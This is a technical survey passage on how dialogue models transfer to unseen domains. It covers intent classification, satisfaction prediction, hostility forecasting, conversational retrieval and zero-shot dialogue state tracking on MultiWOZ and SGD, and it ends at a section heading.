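In their 2019 work on user intent, Qu and colleagues trained models on about 8,000 MSDialog messages to predict the 12 purpose labels, then tested them on labelled messages from Ubuntu chat. Their best model was a neural network that also took the surrounding messages as input. Its accuracy was 0.689 on MSDialog and 0.471 on Ubuntu, and its F1 score fell from 0.713 to 0.538. Accuracy here gives partial credit. If a message is labelled "potential answer" and "information request" and the model predicts "potential answer" and "clarifying question", it scores a third, because only one of the three different labels is in both sets.

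Both corpora are about technical support, so a change of subject can explain only part of this fall. Some details of the models support Qu and colleagues' view that a difference in style caused it. The neural network learned individual words from MSDialog, which would often have lacked the abbreviations and misspellings of Ubuntu chat. Layout probably mattered as well, since a message's position in the dialogue was the most informative feature in a simpler model that used hand-picked features. On a forum the second post is often an answer, whereas in a chat the second message might be a short question or the rest of an unfinished sentence.

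The simpler models' accuracy fell by similar amounts, from 0.63 to 0.64 on MSDialog to about 0.44 on Ubuntu. The researchers helped all the models by adjusting their settings using labelled Ubuntu messages. But the experiment has no model trained on Ubuntu labels, so we can calculate only a source drop, and part of it may reflect how hard such short messages are to label.

### Predicting whether the user is satisfied

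*Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did include models trained on each target dataset. Annotators read conversations up to the point where the user was about to speak and rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied the user would be. The four English datasets were SGD and MultiWOZ, which contain conversations about tasks such as booking; ReDial, in which people recommend films to each other; and CCPE, in which an assistant asks people about their taste in films.

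The researchers trained three kinds of model on each dataset and tested them on all four. These are the results for BERT:

| Trained on | SGD | MultiWOZ | ReDial | CCPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.261 | 0.249 | 0.254 | 0.223 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.233 | 0.256 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| ReDial | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| CCPE | 0.216 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.232 |

The scores are all very low, even where comparing them suggests excellent transfer. The MultiWOZ model has a transfer ratio of 0.233 / 0.261 = 0.89 on SGD, and the ReDial model even scores higher than the CCPE model on CCPE. Each score is the share of cases the model gets right for each of the five ratings, averaged across the ratings. A model that always answered 3 would score 0.20, because it would get every case with that rating right and all the others wrong.

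We can allow for this by subtracting the chance score from both scores before dividing. The ratio for MultiWOZ to SGD is then 0.033 / 0.061 = 0.54. For CCPE to SGD it falls from 0.83 to 0.26, so most of the apparent transfer was due to chance.

Even the corrected ratios are unreliable, because some ratings are extremely rare. Annotators gave 83% of the rated SGD items a 3, and in CCPE they gave a 5 only four times. Each of the five rating levels counts for a fifth of the score, so getting one more of those four right could raise a model's CCPE score by 0.05, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the CCPE column.

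Sun and colleagues suggest that models transfer best between similar domains, and their BERT results mostly fit this. Of the models trained on a different dataset, the best on each booking dataset was the one trained on the other booking dataset, and the best on CCPE was the one trained on ReDial, the other film dataset. But on ReDial, the SGD model did better than the CCPE model, whose poor transfer Sun and colleagues attribute to its small training set. A model's ranking on the dataset it was trained on was also a poor predictor of its ranking on others. When trained and tested on SGD, a recurrent network scored 0.293 and BERT 0.261, but when the same models were tested on ReDial, BERT scored 0.254 and the recurrent network 0.230.

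Later work tried to make satisfaction models depend less on the wording of a conversation. *Schema-Guided User Satisfaction Modeling for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2023) describes a model that estimates whether the system has met each of the user's requirements, such as a museum with no entry fee. When trained on SGD, the model had an F1 score of 42.8% on MultiWOZ and 33.4% on ReDial, compared with 33.1% and 27.3% for the strongest earlier model. The gain was larger on MultiWOZ, where users tend to have definite requirements, than on ReDial, which contains conversations about films.

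### Forecasting conversations that turn hostile

Moderators would like to know that an argument is about to turn nasty before it happens. A forecasting model reads a conversation that is still civil and estimates the chance of a personal attack or similar hostility later on. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, tested such models on three platforms:

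- Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Crowd workers marked the conversations that contained personal attacks.
- ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate opinions. A conversation counts as hostile if moderators removed a comment for rudeness.
- GitHub, a site where programmers work on software together. Most of the hostile threads are ones that moderators had locked, and GPT-4o and human annotators then identified the toxic comments.

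The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for RoBERTa-Large, a larger relative of BERT. This measures how well the model ranks conversations that will turn hostile above those that will not. Random ranking scores the same as the share of conversations in the test that turn hostile.

| Trained on | Wikipedia | ChangeMyView | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 64.1 | 61.1 | 41.6 |
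| ChangeMyView | 65.9 | 66.7 | 42.9 |
| GitHub | 59.1 | 56.3 | 57.2 |
| Random ranking | 50.0 | 50.0 | 23.3 |

Models trained on either Wikipedia or ChangeMyView performed fairly well on the other. The ChangeMyView model did slightly better on Wikipedia than the Wikipedia model, probably because it had more training data. Each score is an average over training sets of increasing size, up to 11,802 conversations for ChangeMyView, 2,508 for Wikipedia and 538 for GitHub.

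Transfer from GitHub to ChangeMyView was the weakest. After subtracting chance, the GitHub model's score was 6.3 / 16.7 = 0.38 of the ChangeMyView model's. It did even worse at classifying conversations as hostile or civil. None of the models in the study scored above 36.2 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes. On a test with equal numbers of hostile and civil conversations, putting every conversation in the same class scores 33.3, so the models must have been putting nearly every conversation in one class.

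Part of the problem was the cut-off, the probability above which a model classifies a conversation as hostile. Yuan and colleagues set it using GitHub data, where about one conversation in four turns hostile, then applied it to a forum sample where half do. The ranking measure still shows a little transfer because it does not depend on a cut-off.

Yuan and colleagues tried to improve transfer by teaching models about speech acts, which are things people do with words, such as complaining, questioning or agreeing. A large language model labelled each sentence in the training data with one or more of 51 categories, and the forecasting model learned to predict these labels as well as hostility. One version relied mainly on the predicted speech acts and much less on the words themselves. When trained on Wikipedia and tested on GitHub, it scored 56.6, compared with 41.6 for RoBERTa-Large, and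 almost matched the 57.2 of RoBERTa-Large trained on GitHub. It did slightly worse than RoBERTa-Large on Wikipedia itself, but relying less on wording seems to help a lot when the new platform's vocabulary is very different.

Speech acts made almost no difference in the weakest case, where a model was trained on GitHub and tested on ChangeMyView. The best score with them was 57.6, compared with 56.3 without them, so this transfer remained poor as of August 2026.

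Trained on at most 538 GitHub conversations, the best speech-act model scored 66.5 on Wikipedia, close to the 66.9 scored by the version trained on Wikipedia. On ChangeMyView it scored 57.6, while the version trained on ChangeMyView scored 67.9. The small GitHub training set doesn't seem to explain this gap, because a shortage of data would presumably have hurt on both. Yuan and colleagues measured how far apart the corpora were in vocabulary and meaning, and found GitHub a little closer to Wikipedia than to ChangeMyView. They suggest this is because people on GitHub and Wikipedia are trying to get a piece of work done, whereas people on ChangeMyView are there to argue.

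Hostility also looks different on GitHub. *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) studied 159 threads that turned toxic and found that the first signs of trouble were usually frustration or impatience, often over software that did not work, and rarely insults. In about a quarter of the threads, the first toxic comment came more than a week after the first sign of trouble, whereas a Wikipedia discussion is probably over after two or three quiet days. Programmers also use words such as "kill" and "dump" technically, which can mislead a general toxicity detector.

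Imran and colleagues tested an older forecasting model called CRAFT on these threads and 207 civil ones. Its best F1 score was 0.58, lower than the 0.61 it would have scored by flagging every thread as hostile. Two general-purpose language models scored 0.90 and 0.85 after being prompted to summarise how the participants were treating one another and leave out the technical content. However, the researchers had designed the prompts after studying the same threads, and the best scores dropped to 0.80 and 0.78 on an older set of GitHub threads. The cut-off mattered here too, as raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the better model's score from 0.90 to 0.64.

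### Which differences matter most?

A shared subject helped transfer surprisingly little. Ubuntu chat was difficult both for a ranking model trained on thousands of forum conversations about Ubuntu and for an intent model trained on technical support. In both cases, the form of the conversation changed from long posts to short, informal messages. The hostility results suggest that people's reasons for talking also matter, since a model trained on arguments about software did much better on arguments about encyclopedia articles than on debates held for their own sake.

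However, none of the experiments changed the subject while keeping the platform and style the same. Changing the subject alone might hurt performance only a little, or the other differences might be hiding its effect.

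## Does training on large and varied data close the gap?

Models trained on a single dialogue corpus usually did much worse on another. Training on a larger and more varied collection might help, because it would cover many subjects and styles. Penha and Hauff (2023), in *Do the Findings of Document and Passage Retrieval Generalize to the Retrieval...*, compared both kinds of training on MANtIS, MSDialog and Ubuntu chat, the corpora they had used in 2021.

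They also made the task harder by having the models search each corpus's whole collection of replies, as a working system would, rather than rank a short list that always includes the true reply.

### Keyword search and dense retrieval

BM25 scores a stored reply by the words it shares with the conversation. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and the formula corrects for length so that long replies don't score higher just by containing more words. It needs no training, only word counts, but it can't match different words for the same thing. If a user writes "my wifi keeps dropping" and the best reply is "Reinstall the wireless driver", that reply scores zero because the two share no words.

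Dense retrieval can get around this. A neural network turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in a typical model), and texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The score for a conversation U and a reply r is:

score(U, r) = η(U) · η(r)

Here η(U) and η(r) are the two vectors, and the dot means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. If each vector had two numbers instead of 768, a conversation at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against a reply at (0.6, 0.8), but 0 against one at (-0.6, 0.8).

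The network processes the conversation and the reply separately, so a system can calculate the vectors for all its stored replies in advance. The BERT models of 2021 process each conversation and reply together, which would take far too long for a whole collection of replies.

### Three stages of training

Pre-training teaches the network about language in general, for example by having it fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles. Intermediate training then uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. The network learns to pick out each text's partner from a batch of such pairs. Fine-tuning repeats this matching task with conversations and replies from the target corpus. A zero-shot model skips fine-tuning.

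The table shows recall in the top ten, the share of conversations for which the true reply is among the first ten results. The web-search models, ANCE and TAS-B, received intermediate training on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages.

| Method | MANtIS | MSDialog | Ubuntu chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.299 | 0.177 | 0.070 |
| BM25 with expanded replies | 0.325 | 0.202 | 0.076 |
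| ANCE (600,000 web-search examples) | 0.111 | 0.124 | 0.028 |
| TAS-B (400,000 web-search examples) | 0.143 | 0.157 | 0.050 |
| 215 million varied pairs | 0.297 | 0.277 | 0.076 |
| 1.17 billion varied pairs | 0.341 | 0.339 | 0.097 |
| 1.17 billion varied pairs, then fine-tuning | 0.307 | 0.387 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.063 |

To expand the replies, a language model predicted the user message that came just before each stored reply. Adding these predictions to the reply gave BM25 more words to match. The language model was trained on the target corpus, so this method was not zero-shot.

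### Narrow data lost to keywords, and varied data won

Both web-search models did worse than BM25 on all three corpora. On MANtIS, TAS-B found the true reply less than half as often as BM25. Training on web searches prepares a model poorly for this task because queries in a standard search test average five or six words, while the conversations in these corpora average 77 to 474.

The model trained on 1.17 billion varied pairs beat BM25 on every corpus without training on any examples from the target corpus, and its score on MSDialog was nearly double BM25's. It also beat a version of BM25 that used expanded replies.

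Variety may not fully explain the result. The winning model started from a different pre-trained network than ANCE and TAS-B, and it had far more data, much of it conversational. Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the model's description page, lists 726 million pairs of Reddit comments, about 62% of the total. The model trained on 215 million pairs started from the same network as the winning model but only matched BM25 on MANtIS. Penha and Hauff conclude that intermediate data works better the closer it is to the test data.

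The figure of 1.17 billion also overstates how much data the model was trained on. According to the description page, training ran for 100,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or about 102 million pairs, which is less than a tenth of the collection.

### What fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning raised recall from 0.339 to 0.387 on MSDialog and from 0.097 to 0.128 on Ubuntu chat. The zero-shot model's transfer ratios are therefore 0.88 and 0.76. But on MANtIS, fine-tuning lowered recall from 0.341 to 0.307, which gives a ratio of 1.11.

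The table's last row shows the results for the same network when it went straight from pre-training to fine-tuning. It scored below the zero-shot model on all three corpora, so the varied data helped more than the target data. But fine-tuning lasted only 10,000 steps of five conversations each, so a model saw at most 50,000 conversations, and longer training might have produced better specialists.

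Ubuntu chat had the lowest scores throughout. Its replies average 11 words, and one of the true replies is "just kidding couple hours", which would be hard for any method to pick out of a large collection.

### Was MANtIS really a new domain?

The varied data included about 68 million pairs from Stack Exchange, the network that MANtIS comes from. Many of these pairs consist of a question and its answer, which is also how a MANtIS conversation begins. The model may have trained on some of the test questions and their true answers, and Penha and Hauff do not report checking for this. It was zero-shot only in that it had no examples from MANtIS itself, so its score there is not evidence of transfer to an unseen domain.

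Penha and Hauff suspect that this overlap is also why fine-tuning hurt the model's performance. The model had already been trained on Stack Exchange data, so fine-tuning it on a small sample from the same source may have led to overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples at the expense of general patterns. They point out that performance levelled off quickly during fine-tuning on MANtIS but not on the other corpora.

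They also fine-tuned a BERT model whose intermediate training data came from web searches and contained no Stack Exchange posts. They report that its recall on MANtIS rose from 0.092 to 0.205. An earlier version of the study, Penha and Hauff's *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues* (2022), shows that 0.092 is the score of a model fine-tuned without intermediate training. The correct starting point is 0.098, so recall still more than doubled.

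This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because such a weak model had much more room to improve with any relevant data. A better test would be to repeat the intermediate training without Stack Exchange and then fine-tune on MANtIS.

The fine-tuning method may have contributed too. Penha and Hauff used random wrong replies for the main results, then tried harder ones that a search had ranked highly. Recall fell, apparently because many of the "wrong" replies were acceptable answers. They checked 90 replies chosen by the dense model and found that 30 were reasonable. Taking wrong replies from ranks 91 to 100 of the search results raised recall on MANtIS to 0.316, slightly above the 0.307 with random wrong replies but below the zero-shot score of 0.341.

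The model was probably also familiar with the subjects of the other two corpora, since Reddit has forums about Ubuntu and Microsoft products, and Stack Exchange has a site about Ubuntu. But the platforms were new to the model, and so was the style of live chat. Fine-tuning raised recall by about a third on Ubuntu chat and by about a seventh on MSDialog, which suggests that the target data helped most where the form of the conversation was least familiar.

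### Training on many dialogue datasets

Researchers had already tried combining dialogue datasets to make models more general. In *The Dialogue Dodecathlon*, Shuster, Ju and colleagues (2019) assembled twelve into a collection called dodecaDialogue, which includes Ubuntu chat, film scripts, conversations about photographs and 2.2 billion examples from Reddit. In their leave-one-out tests, they trained a model on eleven datasets and tested it on the twelfth.

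They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. The averages below exclude the Reddit dataset, because the perplexity of 106.3 when it was the missing dataset would distort the comparison.

| Training data | Ubuntu chat | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dataset tested | 35.8 | 51.4 |
| Only Reddit | 31.1 | 26.4 |
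| Everything except the dataset tested | 30.8 | 24.2 |
| Reddit, then the dataset tested | 17.3 | 16.1 |

On average, adding the other datasets to Reddit closed about a fifth of the gap between the Reddit-only model and the fine-tuned one, but for Ubuntu chat it closed only about 2%. Most of the other datasets contain small talk, fiction or general questions, so they probably helped little with technical support. As in the retrieval study, general data alone beat target data alone, and using both worked best.

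Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *InstructDial*, combined 59 datasets covering 48 tasks and wrote instructions for each task. They hoped that a model trained to follow these instructions could follow new ones. They held out six tasks, removed similar tasks from the training data, and also trained versions of the model with 100 or 5,000 examples of each held-out task. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the six:

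| Held-out task | Before dialogue training | Zero-shot | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most relevant of four replies | 22.2 | 66.7 | 77.1 | 90.7 |
| Selecting the answer to a question | 58.5 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 83.3 |
| Identifying how two people are related | 6.3 | 17.8 | 28.0 | 62.7 |
| Checking a reply against evidence | 33.7 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 77.4 |

Dialogue training made a big difference to how well models chose replies, but very little to how well they checked replies against evidence. The checking task has three possible labels, so the zero-shot score is not much better than guessing. Performance on new tasks rose sharply as the number of training tasks grew to between 20 and 25, and more slowly after that.

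Testing a model on a new task doesn't necessarily test it on a new domain, because it may have trained on similar conversations for other tasks. Gupta and colleagues tested domain transfer more closely with Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents. They left it out of training but kept a few other intent datasets. The model identified 58.0% of intents correctly, up from 14.7% before dialogue training. With ten labelled examples of each intent, or 770 messages in total, it reached 84.3%, so the transfer ratio was 0.69.

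Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *DialogStudio*, gathered more than 80 datasets and trained models on a selection of them. They tested the models on two datasets left out of training: CoQA, which has questions about passages, and MultiWOZ, which has booking conversations. They used an F1 score that measures how many words a model's reply shares with the true reply. Their best model scored 63.5 on CoQA and 35.9 on MultiWOZ, while GODEL, the strongest earlier model they tested, scored 43.3 and 19.3.

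These are large gains, but the comparison includes no model trained on either target, so it can't show how much of the gap remained. The training data also included other questions about passages and other booking conversations, so the held-out datasets didn't come from unseen domains. The extra dialogue training also slightly lowered scores on most of the general knowledge and reasoning tests.

### Newer models still benefit from target data

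Much larger general-purpose models have since become available. *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GritLM, a 7-billion-parameter model that can both write text and produce search vectors. Its test datasets included TopiOCQA, a set of conversations in which people ask a series of questions and often change the topic.

GritLM placed a relevant passage in its top 20 results for 53.4% of questions when given the current question and the last three exchanges. Many questions, such as "Do you know the specific region?" after a question about a conference, make little sense alone. GritLM's score rose to 69.5% when GPT-4-Turbo first rewrote each question to include the missing details. Training GritLM on about 3,500 TopiOCQA conversations raised its score to 81.7% without rewriting at test time. The transfer ratio was 0.65 without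 rewriting and 0.85 with it.

Another general-purpose model, SFR Embedding, reached 76.3% with the same rewriting. GPT-4-Turbo is old by late-2026 standards, and a newer model might rewrite the questions better, so the remaining advantage of target data could now be smaller. But rewriting is slow: GPT-4-Turbo took about 1.3 seconds per question, while the trained model did the whole search in 0.08 seconds.

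Training GritLM on TopiOCQA also improved its scores on datasets it had not trained on. On QReCC, another set of conversational questions, its score rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. On TREC CAsT, a 2019 benchmark, its score for ordering the top three results roughly doubled, from 30.7 to 62.3. Much of the model's initial weakness seems to have come from a lack of practice at following conversations, which a different dataset could provide. Yang and colleagues trained no models on QReCC or CAsT, so their results don't show how much higher the scores would have been with training data from those datasets.

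More specialised subjects may be harder. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested search on conversations in six domains, using 468 questions that the documents could at least partly answer. After a language model rewrote the questions, BM25 had an average recall of 0.36 in the top five results. Two general-purpose dense models did only slightly better, with 0.38 and 0.40. Elser, which matches words as BM25 does but learns how much weight to give them, scored 0.49. It may have had an advantage, because the annotators used it to find passages while writing the conversations.

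Elser's recall was 0.32 for banking and 0.39 for telecoms, and averaged 0.52 across the other four domains. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the banking and telecoms documents are longer and more heavily linked, and that competing companies have very similar pages about products such as credit cards. These features could make search difficult for any model. Without a retriever trained on banking documents for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop is a failure to transfer.

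*Multi-task retriever fine-tuning for domain-specific and efficient RAG* (2025) does test a specialist model, though on company-specific search rather than dialogue. Models had to find the right steps, tables and fields for a request. BM25 placed the right table in the top five 79% of the time, and the best general-purpose dense model did so 74% of the time. A small model fine-tuned on this kind of search reached 90%, even though the test data differed from its training data. For fields, which had the most varied names, it scored 60%, compared with 26% for BM25 and 16% for the best general-purpose models. General training data is unlikely to include many of a company's internal names, so even a small amount of specialist training could help more here than a larger model.

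## How do benchmarks test services and domains never seen in training?

In several of the studies above, the held-out test data resembled the training data, so a good score was weak evidence of how a model would perform in unfamiliar domains. Benchmarks for task-oriented dialogue, in which someone uses a system to do something such as book a hotel or check a bank balance, control this similarity more carefully. Each conversation involves one or more identifiable services, so researchers can leave chosen services out of the training data and test the model on them.

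### Joint goal accuracy

A system needs a record of what the user wants before it can book anything. Dialogue state tracking updates this record, a list of slots with values, after every turn. If a user writes, "I need a cheap hotel in the north for Friday", the tracker should enter "cheap" for price, "north" for area and "Friday" for day, and leave slots such as parking empty. If the user then asks for Saturday instead, only the day should change.

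The usual measure is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot value is right, including the slots that should be empty. This is strict, since a tracker that gets each of five slots right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right in only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of turns.

In practice, a tracker's errors tend to cluster in the same turns. Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, tested a tracker called TRADE on MultiWOZ, a collection of staged booking conversations, using 30 slots from five domains. TRADE got 96.9% of individual slots right and got every slot right in 48.6% of turns, a measure called joint goal accuracy. If its errors had been independent, joint goal accuracy would have been about 39%. The 96.9% is high partly because most slots are empty at any given turn, and a tracker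 gets those right by leaving them empty.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

Wu and colleagues also tested TRADE on domains it had not learned to track. They trained it on four of the five domains, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each domain had been the missing one. The table gives joint goal accuracy in percent, next to the score of a TRADE model trained on the domain itself:

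| Domain | Slots | Trained on the domain | Domain left out | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 10 | 55.5 | 13.7 | 0.25 |
| Train | 6 | 77.7 | 22.4 | 0.29 |
| Attraction | 3 | 71.6 | 19.9 | 0.28 |
| Restaurant | 7 | 65.4 | 11.5 | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 4 | 76.1 | 60.6 | 0.80 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the high taxi score to shared slots. A taxi booking has a departure point, a destination, a leaving time and an arrival time, and the train domain has all four. But this can't be the whole explanation, because all six train slots also share their names with slots in other domains, and the train score was only 22.4%.

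*Zero-Shot Transfer Learning with Synthesized Data for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) points to a simpler cause. The study retrained TRADE without any conversation that mentioned the test domain. The model's joint accuracy was 59.2% on taxis and between 16.4% and 22.9% on the other domains. The study found that a tracker could get the same accuracy by leaving every slot empty. On restaurants, TRADE was right at every turn where the restaurant slots should be empty and wrong at every other turn.

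An empty record can score nearly 60% on taxis because the test includes every turn of any conversation that involves a taxi, but checks only the taxi slots. People often ask for a taxi last, after choosing a hotel or restaurant, so the taxi slots should be empty for much of the conversation.

The original procedure differed slightly, hiding the missing domain's labels but keeping its conversations in the training data. When the 2020 study repeated this procedure, TRADE scored 60.2% on taxis, one point more than the 59.2% for an empty record. On the other four domains, it scored 1.9 to 5.8 points less than an empty record. With full training, TRADE scored 72.7% on taxis, so the raw transfer ratio is 60.2 / 72.7 = 0.83. Subtracting the empty record's 59.2% from both scores reduces the ratio to 1.0 / 13.5 = 0.07.

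TRADE did transfer some knowledge, but joint goal accuracy hides this because a single missed slot makes the whole turn wrong. Wu and colleagues looked separately at hotel and restaurant slots that had a value. TRADE could track the number of people, the area, the price range and the day, which it had learned in other domains. It had great difficulty with parking, star ratings, internet access and type of food, which occur in only one domain.

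Training on other domains also helped TRADE in most domains when it was then fine-tuned on about 20 to 30 conversations from the target domain. It scored 59.8% on trains, compared with 44.2% for a model trained on those conversations alone. It also did better on restaurants and taxis, but no better on hotels and worse on attractions.

Models can be trained for a new domain on artificial conversations instead of real ones. For the 2020 study, researchers wrote fewer than 100 sentence templates per domain, which took a few hours, and used them to generate thousands of labelled conversations. With this data, SUMBT, a tracker based on BERT, reached between 61% and 74% of its fully trained score on four domains and 92% on taxis. The taxi figure again overstates the benefit of the artificial data, which closed only 36% of the gap between the zero-shot and fully trained scores on taxis, compared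 with 44% to 62% on the other domains. The test was not strictly zero-shot, because the researchers based the templates on real conversations from the target domain's validation data.

### Describing the new domain in the input

TRADE recognises a slot by its name and domain, such as "parking" and "hotel", and has little information about a slot it has never trained on. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi et al., 2020) proposes giving the model a schema, which describes a service's slots and intents. An intent is something the user wants to do, such as find a song or play it.

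Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling*, built a tracker called D3ST that relies entirely on these descriptions. It works as follows:

1. A developer writes a short description of each slot and intent, such as "whether the hotel has internet".
2. A program numbers the descriptions. If a slot allows only certain values, the program lists them too.
3. The model receives the numbered descriptions and the whole conversation as one text.
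4. The model writes the number and value of every slot that the conversation has filled, followed by the number of the user's current intent.

In training, the program shuffles the numbers for each example. Otherwise the model could learn that slot 3 is always the artist's name and ignore the description.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on an invented service for submitting papers to conferences. The five slots were the conference, the paper's title, its first author, its research areas and an email address. D3ST had been trained on services such as restaurants and flights, but it filled in four slots correctly and left out the research areas, which the user had not mentioned. The input contained all the information about the new domain, so the model only needed a general skill at matching descriptions to what people write, and its weights did not have to change. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided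 Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) connects this method with a standard that agents use to read descriptions of their tools.

A schema doesn't help much unless the model can use it well. Rastogi and colleagues' baseline turned each description into a list of numbers that stayed fixed during training, and it scored only 20.0% on new services. *Candidate Attended Dialogue State Tracking Using BERT* (Zheng, Salvi and Chan, 2026) describes a model from a 2020 workshop that reads each description together with the user's message. Its joint goal accuracy was 65.3%, but fell to 57.8% when the model processed the two separately.

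### How many services and domains?

The most widely used test of this method is the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, or SGD, which Rastogi and colleagues released with their proposal. Published descriptions of its size disagree, mainly because they count different parts of it:

| Part of SGD | Dialogues | Services | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 16,142 | 26 | 16 |
| Training and development | over 18,000 | 34 | 17 |
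| Everything, including the test set | over 20,000 | 45 | 20 |

Papers give different sizes for SGD depending on which parts they count. *PyTOD* (2025), which still uses SGD as its benchmark, gives the training figures. *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) reports over 18,000 conversations and 17 domains, which fits the training and development sets combined. *SGD-QA* (Zhang, Noroozi and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for the whole dataset. *DarwinTOD* (2026) combines the 16 domains in the training set with the 45 services in the whole dataset. *Schema Graph-Guided Prompt for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) reports 44 services and 19 domains, probably because it uses only conversations that involve a single service.

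The test set has 21 services. According to *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* (2023), only six of them appear in training, and 77% of the 4,201 test dialogues use at least one new service.

### New services and new domains

A new service often belongs to a domain seen in training. SGD has several services in most domains because, in real life, different companies offer the same thing through different systems. Of the 15 new services in the test set, 11 belong to domains that the training data covers, such as hotels and flights. The other four are in new domains: alarms, messaging, payments and trains.

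Zheng and colleagues' model scored higher on average in new domains than on new services in known domains, although new domains should be harder. Its joint goal accuracy in the new domains was 90.9% for alarms, 68.3% for messaging, 66.6% for trains and 60.8% for payments, an average of 72%. On the 11 new services in known domains, it averaged 61% and ranged from 29.9% for a music service to 87.6% for one that finds local professionals. It scored 77.2% on a car rental service from the training data and 48.6% on a new one.

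This is partly because some services are easier. Setting an alarm takes little more than a time and a name, whereas a flight search involves cities, dates, airlines and more. A new service in a known domain can also require distinctions that the training services did not. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the film services in training had a slot for the director, but the new ones also had a slot for actors. Choosing the right slot for "Do you have any movies with Mike Colter?" requires knowing that he is an actor, or at least that people usually ask for films "with" an actor.

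Gulyaev, Elistratova and colleagues (2020), in *Goal-Oriented Multi-Task BERT-Based Dialogue State Tracker*, found that their model did worst on alarms, which they thought was most likely due to the lack of training examples. But Zheng and colleagues' model did very well on alarms despite this lack, and Gulyaev and colleagues' model did best on banking, although the banking service was also new. Gulyaev and colleagues' model also got a fairly high share of individual alarm slots right, so a few confusing slots may have caused most of the errors.

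Larger models handle new services much better. The table gives joint goal accuracy in percent for D3ST and for the 2020 baseline:

| Model | Parameters | Services in training | New services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 110 million | 41.2 | 20.0 |
| D3ST Base | 220 million | 92.5 | 66.4 |
| D3ST Large | 770 million | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| D3ST XXL | 11 billion | 95.8 | 83.3 |

The largest D3ST model was 3.3 points more accurate than the smallest on familiar services and 16.9 points more accurate on new ones. Much of this ability seems to come from pre-training. With only 260 training examples from SGD, the largest model reached 51.0% on the whole test set, while the 770-million-parameter model reached 6.1%. With 1% of the training data, the largest model scored 79.4%, compared with 86.4% when trained on all the data.

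The remaining gap of 12.5 points is only a source drop. SGD has no training conversations for the new services, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio.

### Do shared slots explain the good scores?

Zhang, Noroozi and colleagues note that new and familiar services in SGD can have similar slots and functions. Nearly every booking involves a date, a place or a number of people. A model could therefore score well on a new service because it has already learned most of the slots under other names.

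The MultiWOZ domains give this objection some support. The 2020 study of synthetic data paired each domain with a similar one and counted the slot names they shared. The table compares the number of unshared slots with D3ST's joint goal accuracy on each domain when that domain was left out of training. The "empty record" column gives the zero-shot scores that a tracker could match by leaving every slot empty.

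| Domain left out | Slots | Unshared slots | Empty record | D3ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 4 | 0 | 59.2 | 78.4 |
| Attraction | 3 | 1 | 22.8 | 56.4 |
| Restaurant | 7 | 1 | 16.4 | 38.2 |
| Train | 6 | 2 | 22.9 | 38.7 |
| Hotel | 10 | 4 | 19.5 | 21.8 |

D3ST clearly beat an empty record in four domains, including taxis, so it transferred far more than TRADE did. But on hotels, which have the most unfamiliar slots, it beat an empty record by only 2.3 points. Unfamiliar slots may be only part of the problem, because hotels also have the most slots in total, which lowers joint goal accuracy even for a model trained on them.

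Zhao and colleagues also tested whether D3ST was reading the descriptions at all. They trained versions of the largest model with short slot names instead of descriptions, and with the letters of those names scrambled:

| What the model received | MultiWOZ 2.4 | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions | 75.9 | 86.4 |
| Short names | 75.4 | 79.7 |
| Scrambled names | 73.6 | 64.8 |

Scrambling the names lowered the model's score by only 2.3 points on MultiWOZ, where the same slots appear in training and testing, so the model could memorise what each scrambled name stood for. The

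drop on SGD was 21.6 points, which shows that readable descriptions matter for new services.

But the 64.8% is surprisingly high. The D3ST scores for familiar and new services imply that familiar ones make up about a quarter of the turns in the SGD test. Even if the model with scrambled names got all of those right, it must also have got at least 53% of the turns on new services right, without readable slot descriptions. The lists of allowed values were still readable, which probably helped, and a large model may have recognised some of the scrambled words.

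SGD is still a reasonable test of what companies need even though its services share slots, since a new hotel service will also ask for dates and numbers of guests. The shared slots do make its scores weaker evidence about domains that need other kinds of information. Zhao and colleagues invented services closer to that case, such as conference submission, and D3ST did well on them. But the researchers wrote only a few of these conversations, and they also wrote the descriptions.

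### Rewording the descriptions

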